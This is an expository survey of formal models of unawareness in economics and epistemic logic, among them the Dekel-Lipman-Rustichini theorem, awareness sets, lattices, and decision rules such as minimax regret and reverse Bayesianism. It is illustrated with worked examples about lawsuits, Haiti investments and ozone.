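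### Unawareness and probability zero

The usual shortcut, giving the missing event a probability of zero, treats an agent who has never thought of the event as if they were certain it won't happen. Someone who has never thought of a lawsuit and someone who is certain there won't be one both ignore what would happen if there were. But only the second has an opinion about lawsuits and would bet everything they own against one.

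*Revealed Unawareness* (Schipper 2010) bases a test on this difference. The buyer of a firm chooses among three contracts that differ only in a clause about a possible lawsuit.

| Contract | If there is a lawsuit | If there is no lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | buyer pays $20 million in costs | no payment |
| 2 | seller pays the costs | no payment |
| 3 | seller pays the costs | buyer pays the seller $5 million |

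A buyer who is certain there will be no lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 but prefers 2 to 3. A buyer who is certain there will be a lawsuit is indifferent between 2 and 3 but prefers 2 to 1. A buyer who is indifferent among all three would therefore have to assign probability zero both to a lawsuit and to no lawsuit, which is impossible because the two probabilities add up to 1. Schipper concludes that such a buyer is unaware that a lawsuit is possible, perhaps because they missed the clause in a long document.

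An event is *null* for an agent who doesn't care what any act yields if the event happens. In Schipper's theory, an agent gives E probability zero if E is null and not-E isn't, and is unaware of E if both E and not-E are null.

The test is hard to carry out because, as Li (2008) objects in *A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability*, asking people to rank bets on an event makes them aware of it. Schipper's buyer passes the test only by not taking in the clause. Bets that don't mention the event may not show whether someone is unaware of it or gives it a probability of zero. In Li's example, an urn contains red, black and white balls, but Alex hasn't thought of red ones. He can't bet on "not red", but he is willing to bet on "black or white", as he would be if he gave red a probability of zero. The difference may appear only once he hears about the red balls, when he might also change his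 mind about the relative odds of black and white.

### The ozone example

In the standard model of knowledge, each state ω has a set P(ω) of states that the agent considers possible when ω is the true state. The agent knows an event E at ω if P(ω) is a subset of E. K(E) is the set of states where the agent knows E, ¬E is the set of states outside E, and Ω is the set of all states.

In 1989 John Geanakoplos suggested that this model could represent unawareness. In his example, a scientist who has never thought of the possibility that the ozone layer is disintegrating runs a routine experiment. If it is disintegrating (state a), she gets an unexpected result and discovers the problem. If it isn't (state b), she gets the expected result and learns nothing. So P(a) = {a} and P(b) = {a, b}.

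She knows {a} only in state a, so ¬K({a}) = {b}. She never knows {b}, because she considers state a possible in both states, so K¬K({a}) = K({b}) = ∅. In state b she therefore doesn't know that the ozone is disintegrating, and doesn't know that she doesn't know. In ordinary ignorance, a person can know that they don't know something. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, a basketball fan who doesn't know how Vancouver did against Sacramento can go through all the pairs of teams and notice that they don't know this result.

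But the example doesn't fit its story very well, because the scientist has never thought of disintegration, yet in state b, state a is one of the states she considers possible. Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini objected in 1994 that someone who hasn't thought of an event can't have thought of its negation either. In the example, K¬K({b}) = Ω, so the scientist always knows that she doesn't know {b}. In state b, she is therefore unaware that the ozone might be disintegrating but aware that it might not be.

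### The theorem of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, prove that the problem affects standard state-space models in general. Let U(E) be the set of states where the agent is unaware of E. They propose three axioms.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| plausibility | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E) | an agent unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that it doesn't know E |
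| KU introspection | KU(E) = ∅ | an agent never knows that it is unaware of E in particular |
| AU introspection | U(E) ⊆ UU(E) | an agent unaware of E is unaware of being unaware of E |

Any agent whose knowledge comes from a function P, like the scientist's, also satisfies two properties. *Necessitation*, K(Ω) = Ω, means that the agent always knows whatever is true in every state. *Monotonicity* means that if E lies inside F, then K(E) lies inside K(F).

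The theorem is that, given the three axioms, an agent with necessitation is never unaware of anything, and an agent with monotonicity knows nothing at all in any state where it is unaware of something. The proof is short:

1. By AU introspection, U(E) ⊆ UU(E).
2. Plausibility, applied to the event U(E), gives UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E).
3. By KU introspection, KU(E) is empty, so ¬KU(E) = Ω. Step 2 therefore becomes UU(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω).
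4. Hence U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω).

Under necessitation, the agent knows Ω in every state, so ¬K(Ω) is empty. Since U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω), U(E) is empty too, and the agent is never unaware of E. If we assume monotonicity instead, K(F) ⊆ K(Ω) for every event F, so U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω) ⊆ ¬K(F). In any state where the agent is unaware of E, it therefore knows no event.

Suppose we count the ozone scientist as unaware of an event whenever she doesn't know it and doesn't know that she doesn't. Then U({a}) = {b} and U({b}) is empty. In state b she is unaware of the disintegration but aware of being unaware of it, which violates AU introspection.

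Dropping necessitation and monotonicity doesn't help much. An agent who is aware of E should at least know that E implies E. In a standard model, "E implies E" is true in every state, so the requirement becomes ¬U(E) ⊆ K(Ω) for every E. Combined with step 4, this gives U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω) ⊆ U(F) for any F, so an agent unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to two assumptions, both of which the proof requires. The first is that every sentence is either true or false in every state. Each state then serves as both the modeller's description of the world and the agent's, although a sentence the agent has never thought of should be neither true nor false in the agent's description. The second is that whether the agent knows a sentence depends only on the set of states where it is true.

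### Does the theorem rule out a single set of states?

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, argue that the impossibility theorem of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini doesn't show that standard state-space models cannot represent unawareness. The proof requires the axioms to hold in every state, but a model may include some states only to represent what the agent doesn't know. For example, a modeller studying rational players who doubt each other's rationality will include states where the players are irrational, without predicting that they will be.

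The axioms require exceptions to the usual way of modelling what an agent doesn't know, which is to include a state where that thing is false. Suppose an agent is unaware of E in the actual state. By AU introspection and plausibility, it doesn't know that it doesn't know that it is unaware of E. The usual approach would therefore include a state in which the agent does know that it is unaware of E, but KU introspection rules out any such state.

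Fritz and Lederman give an example with four states, of which only state 1 needs to represent a real situation. In each state the agent sorts the four states into groups and is aware of an event only if the event doesn't split a group.

| State | States the agent considers possible | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | {1}, {2, 3, 4} |
| 2 | 2 | {1}, {2}, {3, 4} |
| 3 | 3 | {1}, {3}, {2, 4} |
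| 4 | 4 | {1}, {4}, {2, 3} |

In state 1 the agent is unaware of the event {2}, which splits the group {2, 3, 4}, and all three axioms hold there. KU introspection fails in state 3, where the agent knows that it is unaware of {2}. So Fritz and Lederman are right that the theorem doesn't exclude every single-space model. State 3 is hard to interpret, but they reply that it needs no interpretation beyond its role in describing what the agent knows in state 1.

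They also prove a new result whose assumptions need to hold in only one state. Suppose that an agent aware of "not p" is aware of p, and that an agent aware of "p and q" is aware of both p and q. If the agent is aware of some event E, it is aware of Ω, because E is the same event as "E and Ω". It is then aware of ∅, because Ω is the negation of ∅. For any event F, ∅ is the same event as "∅ and F", so the agent is also aware of F.

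Whether to accept the assumption about "and" depends on what "aware" means. Fritz and Lederman distinguish three senses:

- *Attending.* In a Sherlock Holmes story, Inspector Gregory hasn't paid attention to the fact that the dog did nothing in the night, though he understands it as soon as Holmes mentions it.
- *Conceiving.* A doctor in the 1940s had no concept of AIDS.
- *Processing.* Someone may have every concept in a very long sentence and still be unable to work out whether it is true.

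Processing concerns sentences, and someone who can process "p and q" can usually process p. Fritz and Lederman take attending and conceiving to concern events, which are sets of states, and a person can attend to or conceive of the event expressed by "p and q" without being able to do the same for p. For example, "there is a sheep and there is no sheep" and "there is a black hole and there is no black hole" are both true in no state, so both express the event ∅. A person who lacks the concept of a black hole can still conceive of this event by thinking about sheep.

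This defence works only if thinking about one contradiction is the same as thinking about the other. Anyone who finds that odd has a reason to prefer a model that distinguishes the two, as awareness sets and lattices both do.

### Awareness sets

*Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern 1985) introduced the awareness approach, which Halpern and Pucella compared with impossible worlds. Each state includes an *awareness set*, which lists the sentences the agent is aware of in that state. The agent *implicitly* knows a sentence if it is true in every state the agent considers possible, and *explicitly* knows it if the sentence is also in the awareness set.

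Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, illustrates unawareness with a firm worth $100 a share. A lawsuit would lower the value by $20 and an innovation would raise it by $20. The owner has thought only of the lawsuit, and a potential buyer only of the innovation. There are four states, one for each combination of lawsuit and innovation, and neither person can rule any of them out. The list of sentences the owner is aware of includes those about the lawsuit but not those about the innovation. He therefore explicitly knows "there will be a lawsuit or there won't" but not "there will be an innovation or there won't", although both are true in all four states. Because explicit knowledge depends on the sentence as well as the states where it is true, the theorem doesn't apply.

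Schipper objects to saying that the owner implicitly knows he is unaware of the innovation, which is like Newton saying that he knows the theory of relativity but isn't aware of it. Also, only an outsider could use the model, because reading it would make the owner aware of the innovation. This objection matters for describing the owner's reasoning, but less for predicting his choices, as long as the modeller bases the predictions on explicit knowledge.

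### Poorer and richer sets of states

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) instead uses several sets of states, one for each vocabulary. The propositions p ("the egg is rotten") and q ("one rotten egg spoils an omelette") from the omelette problem give four sets, with nine states in all.

| Vocabulary | States where q is true | States where q is false | States that leave q out |
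|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | (p, q), (¬p, q) | (p, ¬q), (¬p, ¬q) | |
| q only | (q) | (¬q) | |
| p only | | | (p), (¬p) |
| neither | | | one blank state |

The sets form a *lattice*, with the richest vocabulary at the top, the blank state at the bottom and the other two sets side by side between them. Erasing a sentence from a state gives a state in a set with a poorer vocabulary. For example, erasing q from (p, q) gives (p), erasing p gives (q), and erasing both gives the blank state.

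An event consists of some states from one set and every richer state that reduces to them. The event "q" therefore contains the three states in the first column, and its negation contains the three in the second. The remaining three belong to neither.

In each state, the agent considers possible only states from a single set, which may have a poorer vocabulary than the true state. Suppose the true state is (p, q), and the cook has never thought of q and doesn't know whether the egg is rotten. She considers (p) and (¬p) possible. As before, she knows an event if it contains every state she considers possible, so she knows "p or not p". She doesn't know q, because that event contains only states with q in their vocabulary, and so neither (p) nor (¬p). The same is true of the event "she does not know q", so she doesn't know that either, and the result holds however many times one adds "she does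 not know that".

All three axioms and monotonicity hold in this model, but the proof fails at step 3. The cook still can't know that she is unaware of q, but the negation of that impossible event now contains only the six states that can express q, instead of all nine. The argument therefore shows only that she doesn't know "q or not q", and she can still know things about the egg.

Lattices are especially useful when agents reason about each other. In the example of the firm, the owner considers two states possible, one with a lawsuit and one without. In both, the buyer considers only the blank state possible, so the owner knows that the buyer hasn't thought of the lawsuit. Likewise, the buyer knows that the owner hasn't thought of the innovation. At $100 a share, the buyer expects to get something worth $100 or $120, and the owner expects to give up something worth $80 or $100, so both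 are willing to trade. In standard models, if people are never certain of anything false and their rationality is common knowledge, they won't trade just because they have different information.

Halpern and Rêgo (2009) explain in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* that a lattice corresponds to an awareness-set model in which agents are aware of a sentence exactly when they are aware of every basic sentence in it, and in which they know what they are aware of.

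### Knowing that something is missing

A family doctor who sends a patient to an oncologist knows that the oncologist has thought of things that could help the patient and that the doctor hasn't thought of. Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, model this by adding "there is" to the language of awareness sets. They can then distinguish two claims:

- The doctor knows that there is some x of which the doctor is unaware.
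- There is some x of which the doctor knows that they are unaware.

An agent can know that it is unaware of something without knowing of any particular event that it is unaware of it, just as someone can know that a ticket will win the lottery without knowing which ticket will win. KU introspection rules out only the knowledge about a particular event. The same distinction can be drawn in Fritz and Lederman's four-state model. In every state some event splits a group, so in state 1 the agent knows that it is unaware of something. But no event splits a group in all four states, so there is no particular event that the agent knows it is unaware of.

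In Halpern and Rêgo's first version, under the usual assumptions, an agent can't be unsure whether it has missed anything. Every state has the same language, and the agent has the same awareness set in every state it considers possible, so "I am aware of every sentence" is true in all of those states or in none. Their later paper lets the language vary from state to state. A cook who has thought only of p could then consider two states possible. The language of one contains only p, and the language of the other also contains r, a label for something she can't describe. Halpern and Rêgo say it isn't clear how to represent this knowledge directly in a lattice.

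Rathke (2026) argues in *Knowing that you do not know everything* that an agent can never know whether it knows everything. Rathke assumes that whatever the agent knows is true, so K¬K(Ω) ⊆ ¬K(Ω), and that knowledge is monotone, so K¬K(Ω) ⊆ K(Ω). Nothing is in both K(Ω) and its complement, so K¬K(Ω) is empty. An agent that learns something new can tell that it didn't know everything before, but not whether anything is still missing.

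The proof supports only half of Rathke's conclusion. It shows that the agent can't know that it fails to know Ω, but it doesn't rule out the agent knowing that it does know Ω. The result also doesn't conflict with the doctor's knowledge, because "there is something I haven't thought of" need not be the same event as ¬K(Ω).

### Choosing a model

A modeller can start by asking what the agent would need in order to think of the missing possibility. Gregory needed only a reminder, so a single set of states sorted into groups is enough to model him. The doctor in the 1940s would have needed an explanation of a new disease. A lattice suits this kind of gap, especially if other people in the model already have the concept. If people use all the words in a sentence freely but still miss what it implies, the modeller should use awareness sets or impossible states instead, because anyone in a lattice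 who is aware of p and q is aware of every sentence built from them.

In a simple lattice model, a cook cannot suspect that her vocabulary is incomplete. If she pays for a short contract or expert advice because of a worry she can't put into words, modeling her choice requires states with different languages and a rule for choosing when she can't describe some of the consequences.

The modeller can still use probability zero to predict the choices of one person whose awareness doesn't change. Schipper proves that the predicted choices are exactly the same if the modeller puts the states from every level of the lattice into a single set and gives zero to all those outside the agent's own level. The cook then gives all her probability to (p) and (¬p), so "q" and "not q" both get zero. But these zeros aren't her beliefs, since she couldn't say that she gives q a probability of zero without thinking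 of q. The method also becomes awkward with several people, because the modeller has to restrict what each person believes about the others' probabilities.

If a choice reverses when nothing about the options has changed, any model that holds the agent's awareness fixed is wrong. Suppose a buyer prefers firm A to firm B, then compares B with firm C, whose contract mentions lawsuits, and afterwards prefers B to A. In a standard model these preferences are inconsistent. Schipper infers that reading about C made the buyer aware of something new, though it can't be identified from the choices alone. If no reversal occurs, the buyer may still have been unaware of something at the start, because comparing A with B could already have brought it to mind.

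## Choosing when the theory leaves consequences open

Someone who knows their theory of the world is incomplete may still have to choose. Dekel and colleagues' example of the umbrella and the investment in Haiti is a simple case for comparing the rules such a person might use. The agent's theory includes only rain, which has a probability of one half, so the agent sees the following payoffs.

| Act | Rain | No rain |
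|---|---|---|
| buy the umbrella | 5 | 6 |
| save the money | 0 | 8 |
| invest in Haiti | ? | ? |

As before, the umbrella is worth 5.5 and saving 4, but the agent can't value the investment until something replaces the question marks. In fact, the investment pays 10, or −100 if there is a revolution, so an agent that knew this would invest only if the probability r of a revolution were below about 4.1%.

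Epstein, Marinacci and Seo (2007) think nobody can identify every relevant contingency in detail outside artificial settings like a laboratory. In 1970, Peter Fishburn suggested a list of states that is complete anyway. Each state assigns a payoff to each act, such as 5 for the umbrella, 0 for saving and −37 for investing. But under Savage's theorem, the agent would then have to rank every function from such triples to payoffs just to choose among three acts. Nobody could offer the agent most of these functions, so nobody could test the theory.

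### Assuming a default

Modica, Rustichini and Tallon suggest that people tacitly assign a truth value to whatever their theory leaves out. If the default is "no revolution", both question marks become 10 and the agent invests.

This rule requires no knowledge beyond the agent's theory, and it probably describes well how people usually choose. It also gives the right answer here whenever r is below 4.1%. If r is 10%, though, investing is worth −1, and the rule gives the agent no indication of this. Dekel and colleagues point out that in some settings the rule is equivalent to giving the unforeseen event a probability of zero, although this can fail when bankruptcy penalties are large. An agent that uses the rule has no reason to hold money in reserve or to prefer a short contract. The opposite default, "revolution", would keep the agent from ever investing in Haiti. The choice depends on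 the default, and an agent that has never thought of revolutions can't choose a default deliberately.

### Acts with several possible consequences

Ghirardato (1995), in *Coping With Ignorance*, models an agent that knows its states are too coarse. In each state, an act yields a set of possible consequences instead of a single one. The investment yields {−100, 10} whether or not it rains, while the umbrella still yields just 5 or 6. The agent values a set by weighting its worst and best members:

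value of a set = α · (worst utility) + (1 − α) · (best utility),

where α is a number from 0 to 1 that measures pessimism and may differ from set to set. It then averages over rain and no rain as usual. The investment is worth 10 − 110α, so an agent that considers only the worst case (α = 1) values it at −100 and buys the umbrella.

The agent invests only if α is below 4.1%, the same threshold as for the probability of a revolution, because the set has just two members. So even an agent that gives the best case 95% of the weight buys the umbrella instead. Most investments could conceivably lose everything, so a moderately pessimistic agent would refuse nearly all of them. The rule also ignores outcomes between the best and the worst, so adding possible payoffs of 7, 8 or 9 would not change the investment's value unless α changed.

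To use this rule, the agent must know that it could lose 100, but it needn't know how. This is often realistic, since an investor can know that the whole stake is at risk without having thought of revolutions. If the agent leaves −100 out of the set, however, the worst case is 10, so the agent invests.

Ghirardato's agent obeys a version of the sure-thing principle, but its implied beliefs about consequences don't behave like probabilities. When α is 1, the agent is certain that the investment will pay either 10 or −100, but gives no weight to 10 alone or to −100 alone. If the agent's view of the problem is accurate, the agent becomes more like Savage's as that view becomes finer. For example, once it has thought of revolutions, the set of possible payoffs splits into two single consequences and α no longer matters, but the agent now needs a probability for a revolution.

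An observer can see that someone refuses to invest, but not which set of consequences they had in mind. Dekel and colleagues therefore question whether the theory has testable implications. Costis Skiadas showed how to derive the missing payoffs from preferences by asking the agent to compare pairs such as "invest, and it rains" and "save, and it doesn't rain". But this gives only one number for each missing payoff. An investment that is certain to pay 4.5 and one that might pay 10 or −100 could get the same number, though an agent would have more reason to seek a short contract for the second.

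This kind of caution is also hard to distinguish from ordinary caution about unknown probabilities. An agent that has thought of revolutions, has no idea how likely they are and assumes the worst will also buy the umbrella. In 1998 Dekel and colleagues knew of no choice that would clearly separate the two.

An agent without probabilities can also use *minimax regret*, the rule Manski favours. The regret of an act is how far it falls short of the best act available in the circumstances, and the agent picks the act whose largest possible regret is smallest. Investing falls 105.5 short of buying the umbrella if there is a revolution, and buying the umbrella falls 4.5 short of investing if there isn't, so the agent buys the umbrella, as it would under the worst-case rule. But if the investment paid 3 in a revolution, the largest regret from investing would be only 2.5, so a minimax-regret agent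 would invest while a worst-case agent would still buy the umbrella.

Under minimax regret, the best choice can also be a mixture of the two options. Suppose a planner makes this choice for 1,000 people and can choose differently for different people. By Manski's formula, the planner should invest for about 41 of them and buy umbrellas for the other 959. Whether or not there is a revolution, the average regret is then about 4.3 per person, slightly less than the 4.5 that the planner risks by buying umbrellas for everyone.

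### A catch-all and its value

Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, add a single consequence to the agent's list, "none of the above". Each state specifies what every act leads to, so two acts and two known consequences give nine states, four of which contain no surprise. If the agent gives a surprise in Haiti a probability of q and a utility of v, the investment is worth

(1 − q) · 10 + q · v.

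With q at 5%, the agent invests if v is above −80 and buys the umbrella if v is below that.

Both numbers can be measured in principle. Everyone can see afterwards whether what happened was on the list, so the agent can bet on a surprise. If it is indifferent between winning a prize if there is a surprise and a 5% chance of the same prize, then q is 5%. To find v, one can ask the agent to rank gambles that take effect only if there is a surprise and that include whatever it discovers as one of the prizes. Suppose it is indifferent between getting 0 for certain and a gamble with a 5/6 chance of 10 and a 1/6 chance of the surprise. Then v is −50, the investment is worth 7 and the agent invests.

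This approach keeps the arithmetic of expected utility and lets the agent be hopeful as well as afraid about surprises. It also distinguishes acts that are more likely to lead to surprises from those that are less likely to. In Karni and Vierø's example, a captain can sail from Spain to India by the familiar route around the Cape of Good Hope or try sailing west. The known consequences are arriving safely and sinking. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that these are worth 10 and 0 and that the Cape route succeeds 80% of the time, so its expected value is 8. The captain gives the western route a 50% chance of success, a 20% chance of sinking and a 30% chance of something else. If v is the value the captain expects from that something else, sailing west is worth 5 + 0.3v. The captain should therefore go west only if v is greater than 10, the value of reaching India.

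Measuring q and v shows the agent's attitude to the unknown, but not whether that attitude is sensible. An agent with a record of similar cases can at least estimate q. Under a rule that goes back to Augustus De Morgan, after N observations of t different kinds, the probability that the next will be of a new kind is 1/(N + t + 1). An investor who has seen 20 similar investments end in two different ways would give a new kind of ending a probability of 1/23, or about 4.3%. The rule does not estimate v, and the choice here depends on v. The investor should buy the umbrella if v is as low as −100, and invest if it is −50.

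Alon's model, which Karni and Vierø discuss, avoids having to estimate v. The agent behaves as if there were one extra state in which every act yields its worst consequence. But the agent's theory doesn't mention revolutions, so if the agent assumes "no revolution" by default, the worst payoff it associates with investing is 10. It then invests no matter how much weight it gives the extra state, because that state doesn't include losses the agent hasn't thought of.

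Karni and Vierø give all surprises the same value, whichever act produces them. Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, shows why this can fail. Two vaccines have identical scientific descriptions, but someone expects any unknown side effect of the first to be good and any unknown side effect of the second to be bad. This person prefers the first vaccine to no vaccine, and no vaccine to the second. A model with a single catch-all for surprises treats the two vaccines as the same, so the person appears to rank the same vaccine both above and below no vaccine.

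Vierø solves this by letting the value of a surprise depend on the act and the state. An observer can test for this by checking whether the person prefers one of two acts that have the same known consequences and can lead to a surprise in the same state. The observer can't tell how many kinds of surprise the person has in mind, because a middling surprise is equivalent to some gamble between the best and the worst. Letting the value vary also makes the theory easier to fit to choices after the fact. If someone refuses to invest in Haiti but invests in Peru, a modeller can always say that the person expects worse surprises in Haiti.

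### Keeping options open

David Kreps looked at what people will give up to keep their options open, for signs that they know they may not have foreseen everything. An agent that suspects it has missed something won't want to decide today everything it will do later.

Suppose the agent can postpone choosing between the umbrella and the investment until it knows whether anything has gone wrong in Haiti. It can't describe what might go wrong, so it invents two states, "the investment is good" and "the investment is bad", and gives them weights of 0.95 and 0.05. If the investment's payoffs in these states are 10 and −100, choosing it now is worth 4.5, while choosing the umbrella is worth 5.5. Waiting is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 5.5, or about 9.8, because the agent can then pick the better act. It should therefore accept a loss of up to 4.3 in order to wait. An agent that assumed there would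 be no revolution would give up nothing to wait, since it expects 10 either way.

In Kreps's theory, the agent ranks *menus*, which are sets of options to choose from later. If the ranking satisfies certain axioms, an observer can use it to construct a set of states, without asking the agent about them, such that a menu's value is the sum, over the states, of the utility of its best option in each state. This is appealing because people naturally want flexibility when they don't know what they have missed, and they reveal that desire when they pay for refundable tickets or sign short leases.

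The states are not unique, however. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, there are three options, c, d and e, and an agent ranks menus only by how many of these options they contain. Both of the following sets of states produce this ranking.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | | State 1′ | State 2′ | State 3′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 | | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | | 0 | 2 | 1 |
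| e | 0 | 0 | 1 | | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Menus of one, two and three options are worth 1, 2 and 3 with the first set of states, and 3, 5 and 6 with the second. Both sets give the same ranking, as do all six states together, so the number of states doesn't measure how worried the agent is about the unforeseen. Later versions of the theory include lotteries, which make the set of states unique but still don't determine how probable each state is.

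The rule is of no use to an agent that must make its final choice now. It also assumes that the agent can anticipate how much it will value each option in circumstances it can't describe. This assumption matters for explaining why contracts leave things out. Maskin and Tirole showed in 1997 that parties who can predict their own payoffs can write a contract that leads them to reveal the relevant facts truthfully later, even if they can't prove those facts in court, so they would have no need to leave the contract incomplete. Dekel and colleagues think it unreasonable to assume that people can predict their payoffs in events they haven't foreseen, but doubt that dropping the assumption would lead to interesting results.

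Extreme caution can remove the value of flexibility. Dekel and colleagues mention a variant in which the agent values a menu by its value in the worst state instead of adding up its values across states. The umbrella alone is worth 5.5, and so is a menu of the umbrella and the investment, because in the worst state the agent still ends up with the umbrella. This agent would give up nothing to keep the investment available, even though the option could only help.

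### Unanimity and the status quo

An agent who cannot settle on a single probability for a revolution may still be willing to give a range. Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) drops the requirement that the agent be able to compare every pair of acts. One act is better than another only if it has a higher expected utility for every probability in the range.

Suppose the range is 1% to 10%. The investment is then worth anything from 8.9 down to −1. The umbrella, at 5.5, is better than saving, but the agent can't rank the investment against either. If the range were 0% to 3%, the investment would be worth at least 6.7 and the agent would invest.

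Bewley adds an assumption of *inertia*, meaning that the agent leaves the status quo only for something it prefers. If its money is in savings, it will switch to the umbrella but not to the investment, and if the money is already in Haiti, it will stay there. Two agents with the same beliefs and desires can therefore choose differently because they started from different status quos. The published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), is mainly devoted to making inertia precise and defending it as rational.

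With unanimity, the agent doesn't have to make up a number, and it still gets a definite answer when the evidence is good enough. But inertia can make it miss a sure gain. Suppose the agent is offered a ticket that costs 4 and pays 100 if there is a revolution. The expected gain is between −3 and 6, so it declines. It is then offered a ticket that costs 93 and pays 100 if there is no revolution. The expected gain is again between −3 and 6, so it declines again. Together, the tickets would have cost 97 and paid 100 for certain. The problem arises only when the agent considers the offers separately, since it would accept them as a pair.

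The agent also needs a range for the probability of something its theory doesn't mention. *Ambiguity and awareness* describes how an agent might come to have such a range without knowing its source. An agent unaware of some factor can't assign probabilities to it, but may consider each belief that would be right for some value of the factor, and any mixture of those beliefs. For the investment, the beliefs are that it will pay 10 and that it will pay −100. Their mixtures cover every probability of a loss from 0% to 100%, so an agent that starts with savings ends up with the umbrella.

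### Guarding against models that are all wrong

The range in Bewley's theory is useful only if it contains something close to the truth. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, propose a rule for an agent that has a set Q of models it takes seriously but fears that none of them is correct. Each model is a probability distribution over the states. The agent considers every other distribution p as well, but penalises p according to its distance from the nearest model in Q:

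V(f) = min over p of [ E_p u(f) + λ · min over q in Q of R(p‖q) ].

Here E_p u(f) is the expected utility of act f under p, and R(p‖q) = Σ p(s) · ln(p(s)/q(s)) is the relative entropy, which is zero only when p and q are the same. The smaller λ is, the more the agent fears that its models are wrong. The formula simplifies to

V(f) = min over q in Q of −λ · ln Σ q(s) · e^(−u(f(s))/λ),

so the agent needs to do calculations only for the models in Q.

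Suppose the agent has one model, which gives a revolution a probability of 1%.

| λ | Investment | Umbrella | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (no fear) | 8.9 | 5.5 | invest |
| 100 | 8.0 | 5.5 | invest |
| 50 | 6.1 | 5.5 | invest |
| 20 | −14.7 | 5.5 | umbrella |

When λ is 50, the distribution that minimises the total gives a revolution a probability of about 8.4%. The investment is worth 0.8 under that distribution, and the penalty for the distribution's distance from the agent's model adds 5.3, for a total of 6.1. The agent switches to the umbrella when λ falls below about 45.

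The rule thus allows for degrees of caution between trusting a model completely and assuming the worst. It also offers an alternative to inertia. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues start from an incomplete ranking like Bewley's, in which one act is better than another only if every model in Q ranks it higher, after allowing for the fear that the model is wrong. When the models disagree about whether an uncertain act is better than a sure payoff, the agent takes the sure payoff. Suppose one model puts the chance of revolution at 1% and the other at 6%, and the agent does not fear that both are wrong. The investment is worth 8.9 under the first model and 3.4 under the second, so the agent prefers a sure 5.5, whether or not it has already invested.

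But the agent's theory doesn't determine λ, and a moderate change in λ can reverse the choice. So can a change in how distance is measured. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also consider the Gini index, which in this example amounts to subtracting the variance of the utilities divided by 2λ. With this index and a λ of 20, the investment is worth 5.9 instead of −14.7, so the agent invests.

A more serious problem is that the rule ignores any event that every model in Q rules out, because the penalty for considering it is infinite. If the agent's only model gives revolution a probability of zero, the investment is worth 10 for every value of λ. The original agent, whose theory covers only rain, may fear that its model is wrong and still invest as confidently as if it had assumed there would be no revolution.

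Manski warns that this limitation is general. Decision theory starts from a list of "known unknowns" and assumes that the agent considers nothing outside it. This applies to the worst-case and minimax-regret rules as much as to expected utility. The agent can add a catch-all entry for whatever is missing, but it then has to estimate the value of something it can't describe. It is often easier to limit the possible loss, for example with a contract that caps it at the amount invested.

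## Adding a newly discovered possibility to the theory

Suppose an investor is considering a new port in Haiti. The investment pays 10 if the port opens on time and 0 if it opens late. The investor gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so the expected value of investing is 7. Then a friend points out that there could be a revolution, which would cost the investor 100. The investor had never thought of this, and conditionalisation can't add it to their list of possibilities.

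### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø proposed the best-known rule for such cases in 2013. They named it *reverse Bayesianism*, because ordinary learning shrinks the set of states and awareness growth enlarges it. Under this rule, the old states keep their probability ratios. If A and B are old states with positive probability, P is the agent's probability function before the discovery and P⁺ the one after it, then

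P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

Suppose the investor gives a revolution a probability of 0.2. The old states share the remaining 0.8 in the ratio 7 to 3, so "on time" falls from 0.7 to 0.56 and "late" from 0.3 to 0.24.

Karni and Vierø, like Savage, start from preferences. They assume that these satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility both before and after the discovery, and they add axioms to connect the earlier preferences with the later ones. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2022) summarises these added axioms. One requires attitudes to risk to stay the same, so the discovery must not affect how the agent ranks gambles with known probabilities over the old consequences. The others, called awareness consistency, in effect require the agent's preferences conditional on the old states to stay the same.

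An example shows how the rule follows. One ticket pays $30 if the port opens on time, and another pays $70 if it opens late. An investor who cares only about the average payoff values both at $21 and is indifferent between them. Neither ticket pays anything in a revolution, so by awareness consistency the investor should still be indifferent after hearing about revolutions. This requires 30 · P⁺(on time) = 70 · P⁺(late), so the two probabilities keep their old ratio of 7 to 3. The argument also depends on the axiom about risk. If the thought of a revolution made the investor more cautious about money, $70 might no longer be worth 7/3 times as much as $30, and the same indifference would imply a different ratio.

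### What the rule leaves open

Reverse Bayesianism does not determine how probable the new possibility is. All the rows of this table obey it.

| Revolution | On time | Late | Value of investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.297 | 5.93 |
| 0.02 | 0.686 | 0.294 | 4.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.24 | −14.4 |

The investor should choose the port in the first row and the umbrella in the other two. The better choice changes at a probability of about 1.4%, so it depends on the one number the rule doesn't supply. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) proposes an extra assumption that narrows the range of permitted probabilities.

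A discovery can add a possibility, which philosophers call *expansion*, or divide the old ones, which they call *refinement*. Suppose the investor had thought of everything except that the dockworkers might strike.

| | Strike | No strike | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| on time | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.7 |
| late | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

No probability has to go to a new outcome, so keeping the ratio of 7 to 3 means keeping the probabilities at 0.7 and 0.3. But the rule doesn't determine how to divide each row, so although the probability of a strike is 0.2 here, it could be anything from 0 to 1. The rule therefore doesn't help an investor decide what to pay for strike insurance.

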